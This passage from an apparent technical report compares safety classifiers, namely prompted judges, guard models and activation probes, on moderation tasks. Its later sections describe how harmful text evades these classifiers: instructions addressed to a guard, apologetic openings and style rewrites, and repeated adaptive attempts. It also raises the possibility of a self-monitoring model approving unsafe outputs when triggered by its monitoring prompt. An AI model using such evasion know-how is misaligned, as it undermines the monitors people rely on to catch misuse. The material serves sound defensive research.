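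The second is sticking, in which the model keeps applying the old rule after the prompt changes completely. In the earlier example, which asked whether the user was French, the untrained model answered correctly, so training had made the model worse. Sticking appeared when the new texts closely resembled the training texts. This is a problem for moderation teams, because they usually keep receiving the same kind of messages after they revise a policy.

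Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Simply mixing the two kinds of data doesn't work, though. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 instructions whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens. Each classification example contributes one token to the loss, so the labels made up about one token in 267,000 and had almost no influence. Training on all the classification examples first solved this, and so did multiplying the labels' loss by 125. A model trained on computer crime alone scored the same as before on two tests of general ability.

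The experiments covered a handful of tasks and, apart from some preliminary runs, one family of models. Results depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the best value differed between datasets. A developer therefore needs some labelled data to choose the learning rate.

### Guards outside their own list of harms

Majumdar and colleagues compared two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, with their general-purpose counterparts, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral, on ModerationBench, the set of Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4 was trained to detect a fixed list of harms, so they tested it once with that list and once with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Shieldstral was trained to accept different policies. They prompted the general-purpose models zero-shot with the full Bluesky policy. The two middle columns give precision, recall and F1.

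| Model | Random posts | Posts resembling moderated ones | Harmless posts from organisations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own list | 0.09, 0.42, 0.14 | 0.61, 0.47, 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16, 0.50, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.52, 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30, 0.83, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.93, 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | 0.07, 0.96, 0.13 | 0.51, 0.96, 0.67 | 7.3% |
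| Mistral | 0.22, 0.88, 0.35 | 0.61, 0.95, 0.75 | 1.6% |

On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 with its own list caught about 10 of the two dozen harmful ones and raised about 100 false alarms. Llama 4 Scout caught about 20 and raised about 45 false alarms. Scout also did better on the posts resembling moderated ones, which include many more harmful posts.

A different threshold wouldn't explain these gaps, because Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral were both worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Among the posts resembling moderated ones, Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy had almost the same precision as Llama 4 Scout but little more than half its recall. Shieldstral had almost the same recall as Mistral but lower precision.

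Llama Guard 4 is at a greater disadvantage in this comparison than it appears. It is far smaller than Llama 4 Scout (12 billion parameters versus about 109 billion), and it was trained to classify chatbot conversations, so both the social media posts and the policy differ from its training data. Shieldstral's over-flagging suggests that training on many policies doesn't automatically fix the problem.

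#### Guards on safety datasets

Guards do much better on content closer to what they trained on. Hu tested four of them on six of the seven Safety-Flag datasets, leaving out Ethics because these guards aren't meant to make moral judgements about everyday actions. The table compares them with three of the zero-shot general-purpose models, whose averages over the same six datasets are calculated from Hu's results for each dataset. The error rate is the mean of the first two columns.

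| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.2% | 8.7% | 14.4% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 7.7% | 17.6% | 0.17 |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 19.7% | 0.16 |
| All six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 25.6% | 0.21 |
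| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27.0% | 0.18 |

In Hu's comparison, all four guards have fewer false positives and better calibration than the average general-purpose model. But that average includes Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged most harmless content and which no developer would choose as a filter. Only WildGuard is clearly better than the better prompted models. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because their training data overlaps with the Safety-Flag datasets that share their names.

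The guards miss harmful items that their policies don't cover. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma could still work as filters for ordinary traffic, where harm is rare and false positives dominate. At these rates, Llama Guard 3 would wrongly flag 48,000 out of a million harmless messages and Qwen2.5 32B about 202,000. Changing Qwen's threshold would narrow that gap but reduce recall.

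These models are all older, so the results are better evidence of what training does for a small model than of how a current guard would compare with a current frontier model.

### After a policy change

Fine-tuning should work least well when the policy changes, because the model's weights still reflect the old policy. *Case as Judge*, published in November 2026, tests this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The test set has 5,000 posts.

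The paper compares six systems:

- **Zero-shot:** Qwen3.5-35B with the policy in its prompt.
- **Few-shot:** the same model with exemplars retrieved from a library of labelled posts, which keeps its old labels after the policy change.
- **Llama Guard:** the guard's own categories, mapped onto the four levels.
- **Fine-tuned:** Qwen3.5-35B with all its weights trained on the task.
- **Class-RAG:** a fine-tuned classifier that also retrieves examples from an editable library.
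- **CaseLaw:** the paper's own system.

CaseLaw classifies posts by comparing them with a library of labeled past cases, rather than by prompting a model for a verdict. A model called NoteCap first condenses each post into its claim, topic and most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases, and each one that is similar enough votes for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person decides. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases in the library.

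Each cell gives precision, then recall, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| System | Policy | Safe | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Original | 57, 55 | 40, 41 | 52, 53 | 51, 51 | 50, 50 |
| | Revised | 57, 55 | 41, 39 | 40, 44 | 45, 46 | 46, 46 |
| Few-shot | Original | 72, 72 | 55, 56 | 65, 63 | 68, 68 | 65, 65 |
| | Revised | 64, 62 | 48, 53 | 48, 47 | 57, 53 | 54, 54 |
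| Llama Guard | Original | 66, 66 | 50, 52 | 59, 57 | 60, 60 | 59, 59 |
| | Revised | 61, 60 | 45, 49 | 44, 42 | 52, 49 | 50, 50 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 78, 85 | 73, 71 | 76, 74 | 81, 76 | 77, 77 |
| | Revised | 67, 68 | 65, 63 | 61, 65 | 68, 66 | 65, 66 |
| Class-RAG | Original | 81, 85 | 76, 75 | 79, 76 | 83, 78 | 79, 79 |
| | Revised | 68, 69 | 65, 63 | 62, 67 | 68, 66 | 66, 66 |
| CaseLaw | Original | 85, 88 | 83, 76 | 85, 81 | 85, 90 | 85, 84 |
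| | Revised | 87, 88 | 80, 74 | 80, 85 | 84, 84 | 83, 83 |

The fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12 points after the policy change, while the zero-shot model lost about 4. The fine-tuned model still beat the zero-shot model by almost 20 points, despite its outdated training, so fine-tuning can remain the better choice after a policy change.

CaseLaw's score barely fell when a fifth of the labels changed, but the test favoured it. Its library was updated with the new labels, while the fine-tuned model probably wasn't retrained on them. The paper's main text doesn't specify, but the model scored 65%, which is about what it would have scored without retraining. A model that had been right 77% of the time and kept giving its old answers would now be right about 0.8 × 77%, or 62%, of the time, plus a point or two for old mistakes that happened to match the new labels. The experiment therefore doesn't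 show how well retraining would have worked. CaseLaw's real advantage is that relabelling cases is quicker than retraining.

The team that built CaseLaw, mostly at RedNote's parent company Xiaohongshu, also built the benchmark and ran the competing systems. The zero-shot baseline looks surprisingly weak for a 2026 model, averaging 52% precision and recall on CoPro, a public set of prompts that are safe, sexual, hateful, violent or shocking. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Llama Guard averaged 84% on CoPro, compared with 59% under RedNote's original policy, which fits the pattern of guards doing well on familiar harms.

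CaseLaw also needs far more labelled data than a prompted classifier. NoteCap was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, and the library holds 40,000 labelled cases. The paper calls the system "training-free" because a policy change requires no training. The annotated posts may be unnecessary, since the system's recall on risky posts was 92.8% when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced NoteCap using only a prompt, compared with 94.9% with NoteCap.

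### Exemplars or training data

*Case as Judge* also comes closest to a controlled comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on a safety task. Its few-shot and fine-tuned systems start from the same Qwen model and draw on essentially the same 40,000 labelled posts. Under the original policy, fine-tuning on these posts gave about 77% average precision, while retrieving a few as exemplars gave 65%. On CoPro, the figures were 82% and 68%. With that many labels, fine-tuning makes much better use of them because a prompt can include only a tiny fraction at a time.

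Few developers who consider prompting have 40,000 labels, though. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025) compared the two approaches with small labelled sets on classification tasks unrelated to safety. Prompted models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, usually did reasonably well with very few examples. As the number of examples grew, their performance levelled off or fell, and they generally trailed the fine-tuned models. Their results also varied more, and on one task they did no better than always guessing the most common label.

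Those prompted models are from 2024, and newer ones may use long prompts better. But *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) also found diminishing returns from adding examples to prompts for detecting promotions of illicit goods and services. In two-label tasks, most of the benefit came from the first 16 to 32 examples. Sorting the promotions into several categories took more examples.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Llama 3 8B, given a many-shot prompt with 128 random exemplars, reached an F1 of 97.1% on toxic comments and 97.0% on spam texts, matching or beating classifiers fine-tuned on the full sets of 4,000 comments and about 4,500 texts. Those classifiers included BERT, a much older and smaller model, so the comparison shows what a stronger base model can do with fewer labels. It doesn't show that 128 labels are more useful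 as exemplars than as training data for the same model.

The tasks were also easy. When the same researchers tested posts from the social network Mastodon, with 48 exemplars and several kinds of harm at once, F1 fell from 88.7% on the benchmarks to 79.5%. Replacing the exemplars with labelled Mastodon posts and adding a reason to each raised F1 to 87.5%. This required only 48 labels and no training. A user could also add or remove a category of blocked content with a single example or definition.

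Exemplars add to the input cost of every message, whereas training is a one-time expense. At the prices given earlier for Claude Haiku 5.5, 128 exemplars of 25 tokens would add about $320,000 to the input costs of classifying a billion posts a month, before any savings from caching. A fine-tuned model's prompt can omit the exemplars, though hosting the model also costs money.

Developers can also combine prompting with fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain exemplars. Martin and Roger trained a classifier without human labels. They had a zero-shot Qwen3 model reason about each text and label it, trained the model to give those labels in a single token, and repeated the cycle five times. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels. This process would presumably preserve any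 mistake the model makes consistently.

None of these studies varies the number of labeled examples from a handful to a few thousand on a safety task while holding the model fixed, so it is unknown how many examples fine-tuning needs to outperform few-shot prompting for safety classifiers. It probably needs fewer for a stable policy with high traffic than for one that changes every month.

### When further training damages a guard

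Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that adapting an existing guard to a new domain, such as medicine or law, can break it even if the new data is entirely harmless. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, and tested each on 20 harmful prompts before and after. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

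The researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, which is a poor measure of a guard because a guard's job is to output a label. Llama Guard 3's refusal rate was 5% before any extra training, which shows how little the count measures its ability to classify. Granite Guardian's collapse may be the result of a failed training run, because its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical to two decimal places.

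A larger, more informative test of WildGuard used four sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after extra training. When Hossain and colleagues added a penalty for changing the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the share fell to 3.6%, lower than before the extra training. The same penalty kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75%.

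Martin and Roger's results suggest that such damage is avoidable, since their classifiers kept most of their gains after further training on 200,000 general instructions. Each Qwen3 model wrote the answers it would later train on, so this stage changed its style little, whereas Alpaca's answers come from a different model. A developer who adapts a guard should rerun the labelled test set afterwards and check recall in particular, because a guard that no longer flags anything makes no errors on harmless messages.

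## Comparison with probes on internal activations

Prompted classifiers and guard models read a conversation as text, while a probe reads the monitored model's internal activations. As far as the studies describe them, the prompted monitors compared with probes are zero-shot, and only Tillman and Mossing also tried prompts with examples.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector. A linear probe turns the vectors at one layer into a score in three steps:

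1. Take the activation vector $h_t$ for each of the text's $T$ tokens.
2. Pool them into a single vector. The simplest way is to average them: $\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$.
3. Multiply each number in $\bar{h}$ by a weight, add up the results, add a constant $b$, and apply the logistic function:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)}}$$

Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with $\bar{h} = (0.5, -1.0, 2.0)$, $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.3)$ and $b = 0.1$. Then $w \cdot \bar{h} + b = 0.6 - 0.4 - 0.6 + 0.1 = -0.3$, and the score is 0.43.

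To find $w$ and $b$, the developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the pooled vectors, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the same loss that guard training uses. The language model doesn't change, so for Llama 3.3 70B the developer fits only 8,193 numbers. The developer also has to choose a layer, usually by trying several. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with a layer about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o.

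Like a probe, a prompted classifier computes its final score as a weighted sum of activations. This score is the logit difference between the words "unsafe" and "safe", computed from the last token's activations after the final layer, using the same weights the model always uses to predict those words. A probe instead learns its weights from labeled examples, so the choice of label words can't bias it.

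### Why a probe is cheap, and when it isn't

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs about 16,000 operations per token. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B as a monitor takes about 16 billion per token, a million times as many. Prompting the 70B model takes about 140 billion.

These figures exclude the compute needed to produce the activations. That is fair for a chatbot or an agent, where the model has to process the text anyway. But no model has already processed the posts on a forum, so the developer would have to run one just to get activations, and most of the saving would disappear.

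The developer also needs access to the model's internals. A company can attach a probe to its own model or to an open-weight model that it hosts, but not to a model it uses through an API that returns only text.

### Synthetic training data, real test data

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Such conversations don't necessarily break a safety policy. A frightened patient's question, for example, is high-stakes but acceptable. The study is still one of the most careful comparisons of probes with prompted and fine-tuned models.

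GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages. The researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort, so that the probe couldn't rely on words like "trivial". They tested the probe on six quite different datasets, including medical transcripts, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Half of each test set was high-stakes.

The best probe reached an average AUROC of about 0.92. Zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B did better, though the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Among models fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, the probe beat the 1-billion-parameter models and Gemma 3 12B but not Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma may have done badly because of poor training settings.

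The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

The setup of the comparison helped both methods. The researchers used labelled data to choose each prompted model's wording from four templates, so these prompts were better than a developer's first attempt. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe could learn how GPT-4o applied the label "high-stakes". The prompts used that term without defining it.

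The probe also made some crude mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a holiday itinerary.

Further training on labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probe a lot. In a summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 examples raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B. This probe had already trained on the 8,000 synthetic examples, and probes trained on only a few target examples did much worse. The test covered only the four datasets that had examples set aside for training. It excluded the mental health posts, on which the original probe had done badly.

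### Asking the question before reading the activations

Tillman and Mossing tested a hybrid called prompted probing. The model reads a passage followed by a yes-or-no question like the one in their zero-shot prompt. They then apply a probe to the activation vector at the last token instead of comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No". They suspect that the question makes the model gather the relevant information in that token's activations, which leaves the probe less to learn.

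Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labels to detect harassment, violence and GPT-4o's factual errors, and to classify film reviews. Its advantage over a plain probe was largest when training data was scarce. The zero-shot answer was a strong baseline, but probes beat it when they had enough training data, by the widest margin on factual errors.

When trained only on English passages and tested on other languages, prompted probes also kept more of their accuracy than plain probes did. The methods differed less when the change was between single messages and multi-turn conversations. In all four comparisons, covering two harm categories and both kinds of change, prompted probes that matched plain probes on familiar data did at least as well on unfamiliar data.

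Tillman and Mossing think they underestimated zero-shot prompting because they put little work into the prompts and didn't let the model reason first. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

Prompted probing loses much of a probe's compute savings if the model has to process the passage a second time. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid this by adding a 29-token instruction to the computation the model has already stored, reading the activations, and then discarding the addition before the model replies. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, the instruction raised the average AUROC by up to 4 points for Llama and Gemma models and by less for a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum.

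The content of the instruction hardly mattered. Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, raised the probe's AUROC about as much as using "malicious" or "benign", although the meaningful labels helped at a false-positive rate of 1%. Unexplained letters would make a zero-shot classifier useless, but a probe can work with them because its training labels show which pattern of activations goes with harm.

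### Thirty-two labels in a probe or in a prompt

A developer with 32 labelled conversations could put them in the prompt as exemplars or use them to train a probe. Tillman and Mossing tried both with the same pool of passages. Adding up to 32 random exemplars to the prompt didn't improve the classifier, while probes improved steadily with more labels and eventually outperformed it.

Thirty-two labels are too few to determine the 8,192 weights of a new probe. Many different probes would classify all 32 examples perfectly, and most of them would fail on new text. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which narrows the choice, but first training the probe on synthetic data or adding a question to the prompt seems to help much more.

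A trained probe doesn't lengthen the prompt as few-shot examples do. A standard linear probe also has a single best solution for a given training set, so the order of the training examples doesn't affect it, though a wrong label still does.

If the developer has access to activations and some related training data, randomly collected labels are better used to train a probe than as examples in a prompt. The comparison doesn't cover a handful of examples chosen to mark a policy's boundary, which may still be more useful in the prompt.

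### How much the prompt and the dataset matter

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) report a result that looks better for probes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with about 69,000 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset developed for the WildGuard guard model, and compared them with zero-shot models and guard models on the WildGuardMix test set.

| Classifier | Type | F1 |
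|---|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | Probe | 88.5% |
| Linear probe | Probe | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Zero-shot | 86.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Zero-shot | 83.2% |
| o3-mini | Zero-shot | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard model | 76.9% |

The linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, has only 5,377 parameters but performed as well as GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The polynomial probe adds products of activations to that sum, so it can also respond to combinations of activations.

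The zero-shot model did well to tie with the probes, which had tens of thousands of examples of what this dataset counts as harmful. Its prompt described a general safety policy in a few lines. Oldfield and colleagues caution that they didn't optimise this prompt and that none of the outside models had trained on data of this kind.

The probes learned the dataset's standard. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, the linear probe caught 79% of the toxic ones, but only a third of the prompts it flagged were toxic. More complex probes flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels harmless. Oldfield and colleagues consider flagging such prompts reasonable under a different policy.

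A better-designed probe can transfer better to a new dataset. Meyoyan and Del Corro (*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, 2026) trained probes on all the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, again with WildGuardMix, and tested them on ToxicChat. A probe with simple pooling reached an F1 of 53%. A 35-million-parameter probe that learned which tokens and layers to focus on reached 73%, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 71% for WildGuard.

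### Finding a few harmful tokens in a long text

Averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose $w \cdot h_t + b$ is 4 for ten tokens of a prompt and −4 for the other 990. The average is −3.92, and the score is 0.02.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested a fix at Anthropic in 2025. Their probe computes a score $s_t$ for each token and keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest one:

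$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, \text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

The final score is the highest value this average reaches. In the example, that is about 0.98 if the ten tokens are next to each other.

The researchers trained probes and classifiers from the Claude 3 Sonnet family on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared them using the same logarithmic variant of AUROC as Martin and Roger. The running-average probe performed between fine-tuned classifiers that took about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the main model. The plain-average probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which took 0.6% as much. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that took 25% as much compute as the main model. Some of the test prompts were written by attackers targeting other classifiers, so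 the results don't show how well these probes and classifiers would hold up against people trying to evade them.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. They used only short prompts and conversations to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested some of the probes on prompts close to a million tokens long. The first two columns of results give false-positive rates, and the other three give miss rates.

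| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Harmless security questions | Short attacks | Very long attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
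| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The averaged probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt. The sliding-window probe, which scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. On short attacks it matched prompted Flash, but the probe flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts and missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts without a significant improvement, which makes it harder to argue that the Flash baseline was poorly tuned. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to its Gemini products.

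With far more training data, a probe can outperform a prompted classifier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent probe, which carries information forward from token to token, on more than a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless logs in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. With an extra graphics processor, running the probe slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%. The same automated process produced the training and test labels, which gave the probe an advantage in learning how that process separates harmful from harmless work.

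### Cascades

A developer can also let a probe screen everything and ask a prompted model to judge only the doubtful cases. This arrangement is called a cascade. With a probe score $s$ and two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the prompted model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

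A simpler version has only the lower threshold and sends everything above it to the stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues used this version with a fine-tuned classifier as the second stage. It uses $C_1 + f C_2$ compute, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the compute used by the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second.

In the earlier example, a prompted monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Alone, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. If a probe first screens the conversations and passes the monitor only 95 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, and the two make independent errors, the monitor flags about 86 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones, using about a twentieth of the compute. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%.

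The actual gain would be smaller because real errors aren't independent. Both stages can wrongly flag the same harmless question about malware, for example. But the errors overlap little enough for cascades to work well. Cunningham and colleagues cut costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance, and some of their cascades slightly outperformed the expensive classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. A cheaper cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

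Which conversations should get a second check depends on how common harm is. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This suited their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, but they advise against it in deployment. When harm is rare, the highest-scoring conversations should go to the second stage, as they should to a human reviewer.

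The second stage can't catch harmful conversations that the probe has filtered out. In the example, five never reach the prompted model. The lower threshold should therefore be set for high recall, even if that sends many harmless conversations to the prompted model.

### Where prompting keeps an advantage

A prompted classifier is ready to use as soon as someone has written the policy. This advantage is smaller than it used to be, because a language model can turn the same policy into thousands of training examples for a probe. McKenzie and colleagues generated their dataset in about three hours and trained each probe in two hours or less on one GPU. After every policy change, though, a probe's developer has to generate or relabel data and retrain, while a prompted classifier's developer edits the policy text and reruns the tests.

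Prompted models can also give reasons for their verdicts, unless they answer in a single token. A reviewer who reads that an agent "overwrote the project's history without permission" can check the claim against the log. The written reason may not be what produced the verdict, but it still helps the reviewer decide where to look and which rule to consider. A probe that scores each token can point to the suspicious passage but can't name the rule. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that the dense activations in ordinary probes make their decisions hard to interpret, and proposes probes built from explicit logical rules. Its best conventional probe was more accurate than the rule-based ones but had no readable rule.

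The third advantage is that a prompt can be reused on another model, although its error rates need to be checked again each time. A probe's weights apply to one layer of one model, and another model will store information differently and may have vectors of a different length. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% for probes on Llama 3.1 8B but lists transfer to other models as untested. The training method can still be reused. McKenzie and colleagues repeated theirs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B and got average AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.913, so a developer who keeps the labelled texts can train a new probe with little compute after a model upgrade.

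A prompted monitor can run on any model, so the developer can choose a model unrelated to the one it monitors. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model asked to judge its own outputs might one day learn to approve unsafe ones, with the monitoring prompt as the trigger. A plain probe adds no prompt, so it can't trigger this behavior. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of the problem in GPT-4o, which did well at detecting its own factual errors.

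## Reliability when users try to evade the classifier

Most of the error rates so far come from texts whose writers weren't trying to fool the classifier. Some users do try, and they have an opportunity because a prompted classifier reads the text it judges in the same prompt as its instructions.

### How the text can influence the judge

The model computes the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" from the whole prompt, which contains the policy, any exemplars and the text to be classified. The text should affect the score only through how harmful it is, but nothing in the model enforces this. A label such as "Message:" marks where the text begins, but the model has no separate input for text whose instructions it should ignore. Instructions in the text can therefore change the verdict, as can its tone, its length or a single word. A few-shot classifier may be more vulnerable than a zero-shot one,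 because its exemplars make the model more likely to infer the rule from any examples in the prompt, including any in the user's text.

A classifier that ignored its context would avoid this problem but couldn't apply a policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their default assumptions. Weng and colleagues saw much more flexibility when they made a policy more lenient, perhaps because loosening a policy is a smaller change than redefining safety. A judge that resists the developer's definition may still be easy to manipulate through the text it classifies.

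Fine-tuning makes a guard model harder to fool, because training on thousands of labelled texts can teach it that a text's claims about itself don't determine the label. But the guard is still a language model reading one sequence of tokens. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried several attack strategies on Llama Guard 2. The guard completely blocked one of them until they added text addressed to the guard, a change they attribute to its tendency to follow instructions.

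A plain probe has no instructions to override, but an attack can still shift its input, which consists of the monitored model's activations as that model processes the attack text.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to measure robustness is to collect attacks in advance and count how many the classifier misses. In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the classifier itself, see what it blocks, and try again. A low miss rate on a fixed set can look much worse against someone persistent. If a classifier misses a share $m$ of attempts, and an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

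$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If a classifier misses 5% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers can learn from what the classifier blocks, which helps them, but the classifier may also block every version of the same idea. A monitor that follows accounts over time can also detect the blocked attempts.

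*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how searching can turn up a classifier's errors. It examines 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, from four open models under five attack methods. Human reviewers judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Some of the attack methods use a judge to select or improve their results, which favours replies that the judge wrongly calls harmful. Searching can likewise help a person get past a filter by finding the opposite error, harmful text that the filter wrongly calls harmless.

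On samples balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four fine-tuned judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average. The samples were unusually hard because they excluded every reply the first judge had marked harmless, including most plain refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the judges perform on ordinary traffic, but it casts doubt on published attack success rates, since researchers usually have a language model decide whether an attack worked.

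### Surface features that sway the judge

Some features of a text can change the verdict even when nobody intends them to. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 general-purpose models, apparently zero-shot, which of two chatbot replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. It tested fixed changes to the text. In one version, the models compared each reply with a copy that differed only by an opening apology, so the right answer was always a tie. In the other, the replies came from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies.

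The first column of results gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic copy, minus the share in which it preferred the original. The second gives the change in a chatbot's win rate from adding an apology to its replies.

| Judge | Copies of the same reply | Replies from two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
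| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The first column exaggerates the problem for a filter because, when two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies decides every comparison. The second column is closer to the size of the effect, and a filter that classifies one reply at a time would probably change its label mainly on borderline texts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones weren't consistently more robust.

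Other features mattered less in the comparison between chatbots. An invented source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, while longer wording or a friendly offer of more help at the end made almost no difference. Combining the verdicts of several models improved robustness, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to these features.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested single verdicts from four fine-tuned judges. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in other styles. Human labels for the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with those for the originals. They also tried three kinds of added text that left the harmful content in place. None of these changes adapted to the judge. The table shows miss rates.

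| Judge | Original replies | Narrative style | Most damaging added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
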